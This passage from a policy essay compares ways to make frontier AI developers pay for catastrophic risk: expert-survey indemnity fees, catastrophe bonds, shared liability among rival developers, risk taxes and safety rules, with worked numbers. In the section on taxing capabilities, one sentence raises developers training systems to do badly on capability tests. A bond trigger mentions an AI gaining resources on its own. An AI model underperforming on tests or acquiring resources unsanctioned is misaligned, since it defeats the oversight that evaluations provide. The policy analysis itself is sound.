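Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against the outcome, so the agency can't pay experts for being right. Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method that Drazen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

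score = log(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose the agency asks whether a certain training run has at least a 1-in-500 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. On average, the experts predict that 25% of them will answer yes, but 40% do. The ratio of actual to predicted "yes" answers is 1.6, so each expert who said yes scores about 0.47. The ratio for "no" is 60% to 75%, or 0.8, so each expert who said no scores about −0.22.

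This rewards honesty because people treat their own view as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will suspect that other experts have too. She therefore expects more yes answers than her colleagues do, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. If she believes most of the others will answer honestly, her best strategy is to do the same.

Developers would take part in the survey because they know the most about their own systems. They could reveal how dangerous they think a system is without revealing how it works. However, they would want to keep the fee low. If a developer could reduce a $2 billion fee by 1% by lying, it would save $20 million, so the reward for honesty would have to be larger than that.

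Trout suggests offering very large rewards, or ignoring a developer's own answers when the agency sets that developer's fee. Ignoring them gives the developer a reason to exaggerate instead, because its answers would still raise its rivals' fees. He would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fine anyone who colluded, and forbid participants from running their own surveys of experts shortly beforehand. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

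The survey method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but they may all have learned the same mistaken belief from the same evidence. Their honest beliefs about extinction could also make the fee impossible to pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. The median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing an extinction-level event, and a tenth of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. Even spread over 1,000 training runs, a 5% chance would add $4 trillion to the fee for each run.

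A fee that large would stop frontier training. Perhaps it should, if the experts are right, but a legislature that wanted the industry to continue would probably tell the agency to leave extinction out of the fee calculation.

### Whether the fee sends a clearer signal

Trout argues that developers would know better what to fix under his fee than under punitive damages. The agency would ask about specific disasters in its survey, so developers would know which ones were raising the fee. They would also know the fee before training, because the agency would run the survey about once a year and keep the scale of fees fixed until the next one. Under Weil's scheme, a developer would have to guess whether an injury will occur, whether the victims will win, and what a jury will make of the evidence.

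The fee is more predictable, but it may not reward a developer for being careful. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. He criticises the old fees for nuclear indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators couldn't reduce them by running the plant more safely. His own fee has much the same fault. If the clinical trial's developer spent $200 million on six months of testing and halved the risk, it would still owe $2 billion, because the system's effective compute would be the same.

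The agency could also ask the experts about precautions, and charge less for a system that had been through the testing. The experts would then have to judge, up to a year in advance, how much each precaution reduced the risk. A court would need the same estimate, but the agency would get it from a larger and less partisan group.

Safety research that benefits every developer fits the fee better, since it could lower the experts' estimates for the whole industry. But each company would prefer to let its rivals pay for it. Trout would therefore use some of the money from the fees to match developers' contributions to research, under a formula called quadratic financing. If the contributions to a project are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

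(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

The government adds nothing to a project that gets $4 million from one developer, but it adds $12 million to a project that gets $1 million from each of four developers, bringing the total to $16 million. The formula favours research that several companies find useful. It also gives a company a reason to split its $4 million among four front organisations to collect the $12 million, so the agency would have to check who was really paying.

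### Catastrophe bonds

Weil has also helped design one of the alternatives. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly sum, called a coupon, for bearing the risk. If a disaster happens before the bond expires, the entity uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get their money back.

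The usual buyers of catastrophe bonds are hedge funds and specialised insurance funds, though endowments, wealthy families and life insurers have begun to join them, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking*. These investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably make technology shares fall, so investors would lose money on an AI bond and on their other investments at the same time. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

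The contract has to define exactly what counts as a disaster, and Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger:

- A court awards damages. This is accurate, but victims and investors might wait years.
- A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources by itself. Payment would be quick, but the event might not be a real catastrophe.
- Losses from AI across the industry pass a set total. Nobody has to prove which company was responsible, but a careless developer's failures would affect everyone's bonds.

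They suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable event would move the money into escrow and a court would decide whether to release it.

To give developers a reason to be careful, Reti and Weil would add a surcharge to the coupon based on an independent safety index. Testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research could supply the evidence, and safer developers would pay less. Reti and Weil estimate that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year, and would demand an extra four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain. The coupon would then be

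2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think that could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

These sums are too small to change developers' behavior much. If the cover totaled $500 million, each developer's share would be $100 million. Even if the safest developer paid 10% of its share each year and the most dangerous paid 14%, the difference would be $4 million a year, so no developer would spend $200 million on testing to get the lower rate. With $5 billion of cover, the difference would be $40 million a year. Bloomberg reported that the whole market for catastrophe bonds was heading for $70 billion in 2026, which is 7% of the clinical trial's $1 trillion catastrophe.

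Investors may also be slow to take on this kind of risk. Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on such deals, said in Mondaq's *Record H1’26 Cat Bond Issuance Driven By Rising Sponsor Comfort* that the market now regularly takes on cyber and liability risks. But in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks*, he said only two of the four or five liability deals he worked on in the previous year came to market, partly because of uncertainty about extreme losses. Singh reported in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* that the AI-related bonds brokers were considering in April 2026 would mainly cover data centres against natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes, rather than cover catastrophes caused by AI.

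*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar instrument for present-day systems, with yields that rise when a system's behaviour is harder to predict. That is a more natural use for bonds, because an investor, like an insurer, has no reason to charge more for a risk of extinction than for an equally likely disaster that uses up the bond. Reti and Weil expect the safety index to reduce extinction risk as well, but this depends on whether the practices it rewards also prevent extinction.

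### Making rival developers pay

To raise more money, Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay the remaining damages if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay them all. American states already do something similar when an insurance company fails, by making other insurers pay its customers' claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from factors like its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

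The main purpose is to make developers watch one another. Suppose the clinical trial's developer and four rivals could each pay $100 billion. Halving the 0.2% risk of catastrophe would save the developer only $100 million in expected damages, so on its own it would skip the $200 million round of testing. But the testing would save its rivals another $400 million in total, so they would gain by pressing the developer to do it, or even by paying for it.

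Nuclear power offers some evidence that this can work. Trout's paper on nuclear insurance describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares safety practices. It once got a utility's top executives dismissed by telling the board and the federal regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. Nuclear companies depended on one another because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let rivals inspect their unreleased models. Friedman would exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but that wouldn't make the companies trust each other.

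A developer might also take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has spent all its assets. But he worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, so he also considers a lower threshold with loans that the company would have to repay. He points out that today the public bears the cost when a developer can't pay, and the public has much less chance than a rival of noticing the danger and acting on it.

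The scheme can collect no more than the industry's combined wealth. Friedman puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. Five companies with $100 billion each could pay for Katrina four times over, but could cover only about 3% of the pandemic's cost. With $10 billion each, they could cover only 40% of Katrina's. They would pay nothing for a catastrophe that caused extinction or the collapse of the courts.

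The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law. If victims rarely win against the developer that hurt them, its rivals have little to fear.

### Taxing dangerous systems

A tax would be simpler than any of these. On AXRP, Filan asked Weil about taxing developers according to a model's size or the number of dangerous capabilities it showed in tests. Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, thought AI was different from carbon. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can easily decide what to tax. But two AI systems of the same size can pose very different risks, and victims of AI harms can often tell whom to sue.

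A tax on size would fall equally on careful and careless developers, so Weil would rather tax misalignment. People in the field call the extra cost of building a safe system an "alignment tax", and he wants liability to work as a "misalignment tax" that costs developers more than the alignment tax does.

Taxing dangerous capabilities would be more accurate than taxing size, because a system that can't design a virus is less dangerous than one that can. But the developers of two equally capable systems would pay the same tax even if one system had been much better trained to obey its developer. Developers might also train their systems to do badly on tests of those capabilities.

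Weil's argument is strongest for systems that cause small harms before a catastrophe. When such harms are unlikely, punitive damages charge the developer almost nothing, so even a crude tax would make it pay more.

### Safety rules or lawsuits

A government could also require specific precautions instead of charging developers for risk. In the clinical trial, a regulator could require the six months of testing. If it knew that testing would halve the risk, it would only need to know that the uninsurable risk was more than $400 million, because halving it would then save more than the $200 million that testing costs. It wouldn't matter whether the true figure was $2 billion or $20 billion, or whether the developer could pay for a catastrophe.

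Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that tort law should fill the gap until there are proper safety rules, and support those rules afterwards. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation. A large part of their case is that companies may be unable to pay for the harm they cause (the judgment-proof problem). They add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the harm is so enormous. They also worry about a "winner's curse", in which the companies that release the most models are the ones that most underestimate the danger.

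They still see several uses for lawsuits. Courts can respond to dangers that regulators haven't thought of, and an industry would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. A company that breaks a safety rule is also more likely to lose in court, which gives it another reason to comply.

Weil replied three months later that liability should be at the centre. Regulators can require precautions that everyone already knows about, but a developer that expected to pay for the harm would take the worthwhile ones anyway. Regulators can't easily make companies look for better precautions, which are needed because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. Weil proposed a statute to deal with slow courts and mandatory insurance to deal with overconfident developers.

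Weil also rejected the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. That law limits what nuclear companies have to pay and requires them to insure up to the limit. He thinks that if this makes sense for nuclear plants, it is because engineers know how to run them safely. Trout supports a limit for AI developers' ordinary liability, as long as it is well above what they could pay on their own. He argues that a limit much higher than $200 billion would only make developers do less, without making them more careful. Weil would not always see doing less as a drawback.

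The disagreement is mainly about who is more likely to know which precautions to take. A regulator is clearly better when a precaution is known but the company has too little reason to take it, as with the testing in the clinical trial. Liability is better when the company could find a good precaution that no regulator has heard of, but it works only if the company expects to pay damages. Weil accepts that some direct regulation is needed, for example to protect models from theft by foreign governments.

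Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. In his 2026 article, he says these capabilities are now emerging and calls for government officials or independent experts with the legal power to make sure developers investigate the risks.

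One of Ramakrishnan's new arguments is a particular problem for Weil's scheme. A company that expects a judgment large enough to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a risky new product that could earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has already caused an enormous harm, but under Weil's scheme a developer could be in the same position after injuring 100 patients. If it had $10 billion and expected to owe $10 billion, it might rush out its next system before the trial ended. A court or regulator would therefore need the power to restrict new releases while such a case was pending.

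### Combining the schemes without charging twice

| Scheme | When the developer pays | What sets the price | Near miss needed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based punitive damages | After a judgment | A court's estimate of the risk and the chance of an incident | Yes | Awards too large to pay |
| Government indemnity | Before each training run | Expert survey and computing power | No | Little reward for individual care |
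| Catastrophe bonds | Every year | Investors and a safety index | No | Very little cover |
| Shared residual liability | After a catastrophe, if courts survive | Damages the responsible company can't pay | No | The industry's combined wealth |
| Risk tax | At training or release | Size or tested capabilities | No | Same charge for safe and unsafe systems |
| Safety rules | Before release, through the cost of complying | No price, but regulators must know what works | No | Precautions nobody has found |

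Safety rules are the easiest to combine with punitive damages. They reduce the risk without charging for it, so a court only has to estimate the risk that remains after the developer complies. If required testing cuts *N* from $2 billion to $1 billion, the developer should owe damages based on $1 billion.

Catastrophe bonds can help pay an award if the law lets them cover punitive damages. If a bond adds $500 million to the $10 billion a developer can pay, the collectable limit rises to $10.5 billion. The coupon isn't a second charge in that case, for the same reason an insurance premium isn't.

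When companies share residual liability, punitive damages should cover only the harm they couldn't pay for together. If five companies could pay $500 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe, only the other $500 billion is uninsurable. The court should then base punitive damages on a 0.2% chance of $500 billion, or $1 billion. If it used the full $1 trillion, damages would be $2 billion, and the industry would pay twice for the half it could cover.

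Trout's fee and a risk tax overlap with punitive damages most directly, because they charge for the same uninsurable risk. A statute could give the developer credit for what it had already paid. If *F* is the fee or tax and *q* is the chance of an incident, the award should be

(*N* − *F*) / *q*

The court has to subtract the fee from the total the developer should expect to pay, and then divide by *q*. Suppose that total is $2 billion for the clinical trial's developer, which has already paid a $1 billion fee, and *q* is 20%. The correct award is the remaining $1 billion divided by 20%, or $5 billion, so the developer expects to pay $1 billion in damages on top of the fee. If the court instead subtracted the fee from the usual $10 billion award, the award would be $9 billion and the developer would expect to pay $2.8 billion in all.

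The combination corrects some faults of both schemes. Testing that halved the risk wouldn't reduce a fee based on computing power, but it would eliminate the $5 billion award, saving the developer $1 billion on average. Because the award is smaller, a developer with $10 billion could pay it in full if the chance of an incident was at least 10%, instead of at least 20%. Even if no incident ever happened, the developer would have paid for half of the risk.
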